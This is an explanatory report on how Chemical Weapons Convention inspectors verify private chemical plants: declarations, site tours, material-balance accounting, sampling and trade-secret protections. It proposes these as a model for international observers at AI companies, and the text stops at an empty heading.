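# Chemical Weapons Inspections as a Model for Observers in Private AI Companies

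## Why chemical plants are compared with AI companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, requires member states to give up chemical weapons and let international inspectors into the chemical plants on their territory, including privately owned ones. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. Researchers who study how rival states might make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this system because private companies build most of the leading AI models. Any agreement about those models would need a way for outsiders to check what the companies are doing without taking their trade secrets, and OPCW inspectors have worked under a similar constraint for almost thirty years.

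### What the treaty bans, and why it reaches private plants

Each member state agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The ban covers retaliation as well as first use, and civil wars as well as wars between states, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Members also had to destroy the weapons they already held. They declared 72,304 tonnes, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) in its *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and finished destroying them in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). That total covers only what states chose to declare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of 26 questions about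 Syria's declarations were still open in March 2026.

A toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient from which someone can make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that use. The same drum of liquid can therefore be legal in one warehouse and a chemical weapon in another. This definition covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. It also means that a list of forbidden substances is not enough to check compliance, because someone has to find out what a plant is making and whether the amounts fit a permitted use.

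Most such plants belong to private firms. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why the treaty had to cover them. Nuclear weapons need a large, specialised and costly industrial base, whereas any country can make chemical agents with equipment that is on general sale. Nearly all the ingredients are also used in civilian products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Thiodiglycol, the standard example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Satellites are little help because a plant making ink solvent looks much like one making a weapon ingredient. The office also suggested that a company might make agents for a foreign buyer without its own government knowing.

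Arms control before the CWC barely covered private industry. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, let Soviet inspectors into only two contractor-run factories in the United States. The CWC brought a whole civilian industry under international control, at a time when the United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants.

### How the system reaches a company

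The treaty binds states. It places no direct duty on chemical companies, and the OPCW has no contract with them. *Article VI*, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges each state to open to verification the relevant facilities on its territory "or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". The drafters attached the duty to places because they could not agree on what it means to control an object. For example, they could not settle whether a state "controls" a chemical agent that a company it partly owns has developed abroad. Under the wording they chose, a state is responsible for a plant on its territory, largely regardless of who owns it.

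To keep this promise, the state must make it a crime for people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do. It must also set up a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. According to the OPCW, this can be one or two people in an existing ministry if the country has little chemical industry, or a separate agency if it has a lot. The authority's everyday work is mostly collecting companies' reports of what they make and use, assembling them into the state's declaration, and sending it to The Hague. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* describes a secure online database for the companies' reports and an encrypted channel for sending them on.

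OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check the declarations. These routine inspections imply no accusation, and the OPCW calls them "cooperative events" in *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons*. A state that suspects another of cheating can instead request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the suspected state may not refuse it.

Three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, mainly determine which plants a state must declare. The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* weigh a chemical's danger against the extent of its civilian use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is one step from mustard gas but has ordinary commercial uses, and it is in Schedule 2 rather than Schedule 1. A further category, which the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. Their equipment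 might still be used to make weapons.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, with little or no civilian use | Mustard agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Other dangerous chemicals and precursors, not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Older agents and precursors that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene | 10 |
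| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals in volume | Many ordinary organic chemical plants | 130 |

The counts come from the Director-General's 2026 statement. They add up to 200 inspections in 39 countries, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the Director-General warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 plan. Almost two thirds of the inspections were at plants in the last row, where the worry is about what the equipment could do, as it is with AI.

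### Promises about companies

In the United States, companies currently have the strongest motive and the greatest ability to build very powerful AI, as Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the US government might reassure its rivals. A government that promises another state to hold back in AI is therefore making a promise about the behavior of firms it does not own. The rival may not care much about the distinction between firm and state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of the Google-owned company DeepMind. The analysts treated the private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. Their suspicion has some basis, since the Pentagon has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

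If one state pulls well ahead, its rivals may fear that it will use advanced AI to disable their defences or even end their independence. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically certain, but they point out that the fear alone could tempt a rival to strike first. The leading state can say that it has no such plans, but an aggressive government would say the same and wait. The promise also concerns a future in which the leading state is much stronger, and the penalties that would now deter it from breaking its word, such as a damaged reputation, may seem small by then. Even a rival that believes its present government has reason to wonder what later governments will want, or what this one will want once nobody can stop it. The leading state may therefore be sincere and still have no easy way to prove it, which is known as the commitment problem.

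Admitting observers is one way to make part of the promise checkable. If a rival's officials, or an international body's, could see what an AI company was training and for whom, they might discover a breach while the rival still had time to respond. Observers cannot see what the leader will intend next year, so some doubt would remain, but they may not need to remove it all. Patell and Guest argue that a rival who is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, and unsure whether the leader wants one, needs only enough reassurance to keep it from going to war, and perhaps only until it has caught up. States may also refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust that others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about any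 long period of restraint. An American promise that Chinese observers could check would therefore probably have to come with a Chinese promise that Americans could check.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical case differs from AI because sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Thiodiglycol is perhaps a fairer comparison than sarin, since it is as dual-use as a chip and the CWC still manages to regulate it. Their point is harder to answer when it comes to what inspectors must decide. A chemist can test a sample to establish that a substance is present, but an inspector at an AI company would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the science for that is much less settled.

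### What an AI company has to hide

Chemical firms worry about exposing confidential business information, such as process conditions, costs and customers, to competitors. AI developers have similar secrets, but some of theirs are unusually easy to take away.

An AI developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copied them would need only suitable computers to run the model, whereas someone who stole a chemical recipe would still have to build a plant. Developers also have algorithmic secrets, unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better or more cheaply. Some of these can be explained in a few sentences, so a visitor who understood them could memorize them, and searching bags and phones would not prevent that. Developers guard their training data too, including how they chose and cleaned it, and their plans, such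 as the design of the next model and orders for chips. Finally, they hold customer data, the questions and documents that users send to the models. These often contain other people's secrets, which the developer may have no right to show to anyone.

Governments have a stake in several of these secrets too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States might not need international cooperation if it could keep its lead through chip export controls and very strong security around model weights. An observer who stole the weights would ruin that option for the government, as well as the company's investment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the related concern that the extensive openness mutual checking now requires could speed the transfer of technology between competitors and so worsen the race that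 an agreement was meant to calm.

### Visitors and residents

An observer here is a person whom a foreign state or an international body sends to watch an AI developer. Who sends the observer tends to depend on how many states are party to the agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and found that in two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with many members, inspectors from an institution do the work in nearly half of cases.

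The length of stay matters as much. OPCW inspectors check a declared plant and leave, after at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or an unlisted-chemicals plant. The missile treaty of 1987 used resident observers instead. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons also used resident observers, but its successor, New START, replaced continuous monitoring at missile factories with periodic inspections and data exchanges. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) suggests expense and greater trust as the likely reasons.

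Inspectors who stay at a site longer do not necessarily see more. The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed for years, but their main task was to watch what came out of the gate, because a missile is too big to leave any other way. An AI model can leave a building through a network cable, so an observer at the door would learn very little. If inspectors only visited, a company could start a new training run the day after they left. Resident inspectors might notice the run, but they would also have many more days to pick up algorithmic secrets.

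### The positions and the disputes

There are four views on applying chemical weapons inspections to AI companies. Some people think states can adapt the OPCW's procedures, with declarations, visits and negotiated limits on what inspectors see. Others think such visits would miss too much, and that observers need far wider access to models, records and staff. A third group prefers a more technical approach that would measure the computing companies use without giving observers any access to company secrets. Sceptics think the loss of trade secrets to foreign observers would outweigh any trust gained, whatever form the observation took.

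Opinions differ on whether a government can require a private company to admit foreign observers, whether AI companies will consent, as the chemical industry largely did, and whether the limited access a company could accept would be enough to reassure a rival state.

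## How an OPCW inspection of a private plant proceeds

An OPCW inspection starts with paperwork that the company prepares, and inspectors spend most of their time on site comparing the plant with that paperwork. The example used here is a fictional private company in the north of England that makes about 500 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, the ink solvent that is one step away from mustard agent, at a single site. The rules come from the treaty's Verification Annex, as printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the details of how people apply them come mostly from guides that governments have written for their own industries.

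### The declaration

Thiodiglycol is in Part B of Schedule 2, where the duty to declare begins at one tonne a year. The British government therefore sends the OPCW two reports on the site every year. One, due by early November, forecasts how much the plant will make in the coming year and when. The other, due by the end of March, gives the amount it made in the previous year. If the company decides after the forecast to add a production run, the government has to report it at least five days before the run begins.

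A Schedule 2 declaration names the owner and the building, gives the plant's capacity, and shows whether the equipment serves one chemical or can switch between several. It also gives the tonnage the site produced, imported and exported, and what the chemical was for. Makers of Schedule 3 chemicals report tonnage only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals report even less: an address, their main activities, the rough number of plants on the site and a range for total output. Nobody has to declare the manufacturing process. Inspectors therefore arrive knowing little or nothing about it, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms.

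### How the OPCW chooses a site

The OPCW can routinely inspect a site only if the site exceeds a second, higher threshold. For Schedule 2 chemicals, this is ten times the declaration threshold, or 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol, and the fictional plant is far above that. The other terms of an inspection, including facility agreements and managed access, also vary by category. A facility agreement is a standing agreement between a state and the OPCW on how inspectors will work at a particular site. Managed access means negotiated limits on what inspectors see, together with a duty to answer their compliance questions in some other way.

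| Category | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice | Maximum duration | Yearly limit per site | Degree of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared facility; laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first inspection) | None in the treaty | None in the treaty | Widest: a facility agreement is compulsory, and the OPCW may install monitoring instruments |
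| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | Two | Declared plants and relevant records; other areas under the facility agreement or managed access |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Two | Declared plants; records and other areas only as far as the state agrees |
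| Other chemical production facilities | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Two | As for Schedule 3, and the state may use managed access even in the declared plants |

Inspectors and the state can agree to extend any of these visits. In general, plants with more dangerous chemicals get less notice and longer inspections. The plants in the last row receive the most inspections, but theirs are the least intensive. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the Indian National Authority's training manual for officials who escort inspectors, describes a visit to such a plant as usually a kind of site tour.

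The OPCW decides how often to inspect a Schedule 2 site based on the risk it poses. A newly declared site gets a first inspection within a year, when inspectors assess that risk from how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and can make, and how easily someone could convert the equipment to weapons production. The OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) lists the frequencies it had just adopted, which were two inspections over ten years for a low-risk site, two or three for a medium-risk site, and three or four for a high-risk site. In Britain, Schedule 2 sites have had an inspection every three to four years on average. The OPCW must also vary its timing so that no company can predict exactly when its next inspection will be.

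A computer selects sites in the two lower categories at random, giving weight to an even geographical spread and to what the OPCW knows about each site. Across both categories combined, a country can receive at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5 percent of its declared sites if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites therefore has a limit of eight, and one with 340 or more has a limit of 20.

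### Notice and arrival

The fictional company gets at least two days' warning. The OPCW's Director-General notifies the British government of the site, the arrival time and the inspectors' names, and the government has one hour to acknowledge the message. Officials then telephone the company straight away. In the United States, this job falls partly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that escorts inspectors at private plants. BIS's regulations, *Part 716*, give the company four hours to consent. If it doesn't, BIS seeks a warrant.

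In two days, a plant probably could not consistently rewrite three years of purchase, production and sales records, though it could move some drums. Those records are a large part of what the inspectors come to see.

The team usually has two to four inspectors. They are full-time OPCW employees who travel on United Nations passports, and the host government has accepted each of them in advance. Officials meet them at a designated airport and check their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, against a list that all member states have approved. The officials can turn away anything that does not match. The government then has 12 hours to bring the team to the site. In Britain the escorts, or host team, are normally two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. They stay with the inspectors throughout.

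At the airport the inspectors also hand over their mandate, the Director-General's written instructions for the visit, which they may not go beyond. At a Schedule 2 site, they must check that the site's activities match its declaration, that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites and unlisted-chemicals plants, the treaty requires only the first two checks.

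### The briefing and the tour

Company staff open the visit with a briefing on the site, its products, its safety rules and the basis of its declaration. The treaty limits the briefing to three hours, and the UK National Authority considers one hour usually enough. This time does not count towards the 96 hours, according to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. Since the declaration leaves out the manufacturing process, inspectors often get their first explanation of it from the company they are inspecting, and they can test that explanation during the rest of the visit.

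Next, the inspectors usually take a quick orientation tour, which the treaty does not require. American officials call it a "windshield tour" because the visitors can see a large site from a vehicle. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* advises companies to plan the route beforehand with the host team so that it avoids sensitive areas. The inspectors then set out which buildings they want to enter and in what order, and discuss this plan with the host team and the company.

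### Inside the plant

The physical inspection follows the chemical through the site. Inspectors may look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes that carry them to the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They can also ask to see locked buildings and disused plants. They may not operate anything themselves, so if they want a valve opened or a tank level measured, they ask the staff to do it.

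Similar rules apply to evidence. Company or government staff take the photographs, and each side keeps a copy. Inspectors may interview any employee, but a government representative must be in the room and can object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the inspectors can record a refusal in their report. This arrangement would discourage an employee who wanted to reveal something, so interviews are presumably better for clearing up technical confusion than for uncovering a conspiracy.

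Inspectors rarely find a nerve agent itself, so they check for Schedule 1 chemicals largely by looking for the safety measures, security and other conditions that such work would need. They therefore ask to visit the first-aid room, the fire station and the security office. BIS gives American companies a list of the signs. Some relate to the danger to workers, such as heavy protective clothing, decontamination equipment, gas detectors, emergency shelters and a medical room prepared for exposure to warfare agents. Others relate to secrecy and force, such as military guards, dogs, motion detectors, blast protection and a location near a government installation. Inspectors also check what metal the vessels are made of, because some ways of making chemical weapons would corrode ordinary equipment.

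Many of these features are innocent. American regulations require some of them, and any well-run chemical plant has alarms and marked evacuation routes. An inspector therefore has to consider whether the precautions fit the product. A firm that claims to make ink solvent could easily explain its gas detectors, but would struggle to explain soldiers at the gate and a stock of nerve agent antidote. The method also depends on cheats protecting their workers, since a government willing to let them die would leave fewer signs.

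BIS encourages companies to point out during the tour which of these signs are missing. Inspectors cannot prove by walking around that a plant has no hidden weapons line, but each missing precaution makes one a little less likely.

### Balancing the books

The inspectors then review the company's records. At a Schedule 2 site in Britain, they cover the previous three calendar years and the current year so far. They trace the annual figure in the declaration to the sheets for individual batches and choose a few to check in full. They also look at invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. The records can expose more commercial information than the walk through the plant, since a sales ledger shows who buys how much.

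The main tool is the material balance, an account of everything that entered and left the site. It depends on three terms that Article II of the treaty defines, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*. Producing a chemical means forming it through a reaction. Processing means purifying it or mixing it into a product without turning it into another chemical. Consuming means converting it into another chemical.

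For a producer, the stock at the start of the year plus the amount produced should equal the amount that left the site plus the stock at the end:

opening stock + production = transfers out + closing stock

Suppose the fictional company began last year with 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in its tanks and produced another 500 tonnes. Customers received 492 tonnes, and 46 tonnes were left on 31 December. The opening stock and production add up to 540 tonnes, but the deliveries and closing stock add up to only 538, so 2 tonnes are missing.

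That gap is 0.4 percent of the year's production, and the company has to explain it. BIS mentions waste, reblending, calculation errors and material left in drums and tank wagons as ordinary causes. Here, the waste log might show that 1.6 tonnes of substandard solvent went to an incinerator, and the company might estimate that the other 0.4 tonnes stuck to the insides of drums. The inspectors can check the first figure against the incinerator's receipts. The second is only an estimate, but it is small and plausible. The outcome would be very different if the company could not account for 50 tonnes or had lost the records.

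One of the firm's customers might convert thiodiglycol into another chemical. This customer produces none itself, so purchases take the place of production, and the amount used up takes the place of sales:

opening stock + amount received = amount consumed + closing stock

If it started with 15 tonnes, received 120, consumed 122 and had 12.5 left, the two sides are 135 and 134.5 tonnes, and it has half a tonne to explain. Any thiodiglycol that it resold would go on the right side too. (BIS's page has a misprint here. It puts the amount consumed on both sides, where it cancels out, so that the equation would only show whether the stock had changed.)

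A balance like this catches material that the company recorded and then lost track of. It would not catch a batch that the company kept off its books, because both sides of the equation would leave it out. To find such a batch, inspectors need records that the company keeps for other reasons. The UK National Authority tells Schedule 2 firms to have records of raw material purchases, dispatches and maintenance downtime ready. A plant that bought enough ingredients for 600 tonnes and declared 500 would have to explain the difference, and so would a plant that used up raw materials while its records showed it shut for repairs.

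A firm could also falsify its consumption figure by claiming to have used up thiodiglycol that it had really sent to a weapons maker. But the reaction should have yielded a predictable amount of some other product, and if that product is not in the warehouse or the sales ledger, the claim looks doubtful. To cheat successfully, the firm would need several sets of false records that agree with one another and with the contents of the tanks, and suppliers and customers hold some of the matching paperwork.

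The lower categories get a quicker check, although governments differ on what it should include. The UK National Authority expects a material balance at Schedule 3 sites as well. BIS considers one unnecessary because the company declared only a range, and suggests spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports. At plants making unlisted chemicals, inspectors only confirm the approximate total for the previous year.

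### Sampling

An inspector cannot tell what is in a steel vessel by looking at it, and the label and logbook could both be false. Chemical analysis is the OPCW's only way to screen the contents for undeclared chemicals. The treaty makes sampling compulsory in principle at Schedule 2 sites and optional at Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemicals sites. In practice, inspectors take samples only occasionally at all of these sites. The OPCW began sampling at Schedule 2 plants only in September 2006, more than nine years after the treaty took effect, and had completed 13 inspections with sampling in 13 countries by March 2008. Those inspections found no undeclared scheduled chemicals in production or use.

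Company staff draw the sample while the inspectors and the host team watch, and the government may keep part of it in case of a later dispute. Two extra inspectors, both analytical chemists, test it at the site if there is room and otherwise at a nearby laboratory. In the first 13 inspections, sampling and testing added about 15,000 euros per visit, and the teams generally took one to three samples.

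Inspectors use a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components. The spectrometer then breaks each component into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, which produces a pattern characteristic of that substance. Software compares the patterns with the OPCW's database of treaty-relevant chemicals.

The comparison can protect a company's secrets because the inspectors do not need to identify everything in the sample. The OPCW describes the purpose of its analysis as proving that a particular scheduled chemical is present or absent. A full analysis of the fictional firm's solvent might reveal its additives and, through its impurities, how the firm makes it, but would not help establish whether the tank contains mustard agent. The instrument therefore has a "blinded" mode, in which the chemists see only matches with the OPCW database.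 It also has an "open" mode, in which they see the whole result and can look up unknown substances in commercial libraries. In the 2006–2008 inspections, the chemists also tested only for the presence of chemicals, not their amounts.

Eleven of the 13 inspections used the open mode and two used the blinded mode. The OPCW had argued that the open mode would help settle ambiguous results, and most host governments were satisfied that it would not reveal confidential information.

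The early inspections also showed that a simple yes-or-no result can mislead. In several of them, the instrument detected traces of chemicals that matched the database. These were impurities expected from the plant's normal chemistry, but the inspectors could recognize this only because they knew something about the process. The OPCW concluded that a rough measure of quantity would help in such cases. At one site, the database lacked three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals the company had declared, so a search limited to the database would have missed them. A sample also covers only what is in the vessel that day. For these reasons, the OPCW uses sampling to supplement the records check and the tour.

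### The findings

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors give the host team and the company a written draft of their preliminary findings. The company can correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information. The leaders of the inspection team and the host team then sign the document. Under the treaty, the host's signature means only that the government has taken note of the findings, so a government that disagrees can still sign. It can also add written comments to the final report.

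The inspectors have ten days after the inspection to prepare that report. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how well the host cooperated. Dissenting inspectors can attach their own observations. The inspected government sees the report first, and the Director-General receives it within 30 days, along with the government's comments, if any. The OPCW keeps the report confidential.

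BIS tells companies that there is no pass or fail grade, but inspectors do sort the problems they find by seriousness. A wrong address or product code is common, and the company usually corrects it in the next declaration. An undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure becomes an "issue requiring further attention", and the government has to correct and resubmit the declaration. The most serious entry is an "uncertainty". Inspectors record one when missing documents prevent them from completing the material balance, or when the company has not let them see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. The Director-General then asks the government for an explanation and, if doubts remain, must inform the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of member states. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

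The UK National Authority says uncertainties are very rare. Widespread compliance could explain this, but so could inspectors seldom looking where a cheat would hide something. Routine inspections cover only sites that states have declared, which would not include a secret weapons plant.

### What the method depends on

The material balance works because thiodiglycol is a physical substance. If someone diverts 20 tonnes, the plant has 20 tonnes less, and a truck has to carry them somewhere. But if an employee of an AI company sent a copy of its model weights abroad, the original would stay where it was, so a stock count would show nothing missing.

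Inspectors who take samples can ignore most of what is in a tank because governments have already agreed on a list of chemicals to look for, and chemists have recorded the instrument readings those chemicals produce. Governments have to update the list as new weapons appear. Member states added Novichok-type nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in June 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. Until then the treaty's general ban covered these agents, but they were not among the Schedule 1 chemicals whose absence routine inspectors had to verify.

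The inspectors' questions are also narrow enough to have definite answers. At the fictional plant, they need to find out whether the site holds any mustard agent and whether last year's 500 tonnes went where the records show. A competent outsider can usually answer both questions within 96 hours without learning how the company makes its solvent more cheaply than its competitors.

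## How the treaty protects trade secrets

Inspectors at the fictional thiodiglycol plant need to read its batch records and sales ledger, which would also interest a competitor. Two documents govern how such information is handled. The first is the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. It is part of the treaty and has the same legal force as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The second is the Policy on Confidentiality, a much longer set of procedures that member states adopted in 1997 (OPCW 2017 gives the revised text). Under both, the OPCW may ask only for the information it needs and must inspect in the least intrusive way that is still effective.

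### Before the visit

Governments can keep out individual inspectors. Under the *General Rules of Verification* in the treaty's Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the OPCW sends each member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of the inspectors it proposes to use. The state has 30 days to reject any of them, without giving a reason, and those it rejects may not take part in inspections on its territory. A state can also reject someone it accepted earlier, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may not remove anyone from that team. These limits prevent a government from waiting for the announcement and then removing the inspector who knows most about the plant.

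The right to object to an inspector belongs to the state. A company that suspects an inspector has ties to a competitor must persuade its government to object before the company knows that an inspection is coming.

Vetting matters because a government has little power over inspectors once they arrive. Inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats. The host team can check their equipment, but officials may not arrest them or search their papers, including their notebooks. Inspectors may also send coded messages to their headquarters in The Hague.

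Facility agreements settle many arguments in advance. A new Schedule 1 facility must have one before starting work. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors draft the agreement during their first inspection, unless the state and the OPCW agree that none is needed. The agreement specifies which areas the inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they will take and test samples, and where on the site confidential papers will be kept. At the fictional plant, it might let inspectors walk through the research laboratory but not read the notebooks there. The company is not a party to the agreement, but the OPCW policy provides for company representatives to join the consultations.

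The company also has to work out what its secrets are. In the United States, BIS makes this entirely the company's responsibility and warns that it will not treat information as confidential unless the company has identified it to the host team. Without the company's help, even an official who knows the treaty well may not realize that a particular gauge reading explains why one firm's solvent is cheaper than another's. The UK National Authority likewise advises companies to identify confidential information that is irrelevant to the inspection and to raise any concerns in the opening briefing.

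### Managed access

During the visit, the company and the host team protect secrets mainly through managed access. The treaty lists managed access techniques in its rules for challenge inspections. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces those rules. British and American officials recommend largely the same techniques for routine inspections.

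The simplest method is shrouding, which means covering a display or a piece of equipment. Suppose the fictional company runs its reactor at an unusual temperature that gives a purer solvent. A cloth over the temperature gauge would hide the secret, and the inspectors could still follow the pipes and count the tanks. But the cloth also shows the inspectors where the secret is. BIS therefore offers an alternative called "hide in place", in which staff leave the equipment uncovered and plan the route and the presentation to avoid drawing attention to it.

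Staff can also remove sensitive papers from offices and redact the records inspectors read. They could black out the temperature column in a batch record and leave the dates and tonnages, which are all the inspectors need for the material balance. Customers' names are harder to redact, because the inspectors have to check that nobody is diverting the solvent to weapons. The company might replace the names with code letters and then show the full invoices for a few customers the inspectors choose.

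The UK National Authority recommends logging off computers and switching off instrument displays that are unrelated to the inspection, so that visitors can't read the screens as they pass. It limits this to unrelated systems because the others may hold production records. Logging off does little to hinder an inspection at a chemical plant, because the chemicals are in tanks. An AI developer's models and the records of how staff trained them are all on computers, so logging off would often prevent an observer from checking them.

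A planned route that avoids sensitive areas is fairly weak protection, because inspectors choose what to inspect and can ask to leave the route. In the United States, the leader of the host team decides whether such a request is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection.

The company can also ask that only one inspector enter a particular room. Fewer people then learn the secret, and if it leaks there are fewer suspects. The treaty lists this technique for exceptional cases, perhaps because the rest of the team has to rely on one colleague's account.

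One of these techniques, random selective access, lets the inspectors choose which parts of an area to open while the company keeps the rest closed. Suppose a site has 20 similar storerooms and the inspectors may open any five, leaving 15 closed. If the company has hidden illegal drums in one room, the inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding them. If it has hidden drums in three rooms, they have about a 60 percent chance of finding some. The same method works for filing cabinets or a stack of documents that the company has redacted. It depends on the company not knowing the choice in advance, and it is much less useful where a site has only one sensitive room, since the inspectors then either see that room or do not.

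### The duty to answer another way

Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, a state may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, but it must still show that it is complying with the treaty. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it has to address their question in some other way. For instance, if the fictional company has a pilot plant for an unrelated new product, it might let an inspector look in from the doorway, or lift part of the cover from a vessel to show that the pipework could not handle a nerve agent. The treaty mentions both as possible solutions.

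The duty differs between the two kinds of inspection. At a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant, the inspectors start with a right to unimpeded access to the declared plant, subject to any facility agreement, and the company or the state must justify each exception. The inspectors are mostly checking a declaration, so their questions are limited. If something remains unclear, the state must explain it during the visit, and the inspectors can ask for a photograph of the object or building concerned. If the matter is still unresolved, they may have to record an uncertainty.

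A challenge inspection follows another state's specific accusation about a site, which might be an undeclared military laboratory. The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate access to each place from the start. The treaty requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account constitutional limits on searches and property rights, and lets it take measures to protect national security. In exchange, the state's duty to offer substitutes for full access is much more explicit than in the general rules. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show that each building, container or vehicle the inspectors could not fully examine has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

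This duty only requires a state to try, so the state could fail or just pretend to try. The inspectors cannot force their way in, but their report must assess how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their work. The other member states can then draw their own conclusions.

A state facing a challenge inspection also has time to prepare, because it may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before giving them access to the site. Staff can use this time to put away confidential papers, but they could also use it to remove evidence of a violation. Inspectors therefore watch the exits once they reach the site and may inspect departing vehicles, though they may not search people or private cars.

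The accusing state may send its own representative, whom the treaty calls an observer. The inspection team may not include citizens of either the accusing or the accused state. The observer sees only what the accused state allows, but can make recommendations to the inspectors and contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. This is the closest the chemical treaty comes to letting a rival government's official into a private plant. Under the OPCW policy, the accusing state is responsible for whatever its observer learns and must have legal penalties in place in case the observer reveals it.

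These rules have barely been tested. According to the UK National Authority, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and some other countries have held practice ones. In routine inspections, where governments do have experience, the authority tells companies to use managed access sparingly. A company that uses it by default will arouse suspicion and attract more requests for information, and may end up revealing more than if it had hidden only what mattered.

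### What leaves the site

Records are safest if they never leave the inspected site. Under the Confidentiality Annex, photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one site can stay there under lock and key, for inspectors to reread at the next visit. The OPCW policy suggests the same treatment for process diagrams, technical settings and detailed customer lists.

The inspectors give the host team a list of the samples they take away and copies of all the written information. They may take information that the state considers confidential only if the state has a copy or consents. In Britain, the host team also checks that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives before they leave.

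The state may not keep a fact out of the inspectors' preliminary findings if, after discussing it fully with the state, they still consider it relevant to compliance. Without this rule, a government could keep evidence of a violation out of the findings by labeling it a trade secret.

Inspectors also pick up information by accident. The policy defines information broadly enough to include dust on clothing and chemical traces in filters, because a competitor's chemist might learn something about a process from them. A state can ask inspectors to change their clothes, clean their instruments or leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area. If cleaning is not enough, the OPCW can take the equipment away under joint seal and decontaminate it while the state's representative watches. As a last resort, it can leave the equipment behind. Inspectors may not write down irrelevant secrets they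 happen to see, or discuss them even with their own team.

Inspectors still leave with what they remember. A chemical company may be able to tolerate this, because a glance at a reactor seldom reveals enough to copy a whole process. An AI developer has more reason to worry, because its algorithmic secrets are easier to memorize.

### Inside the OPCW

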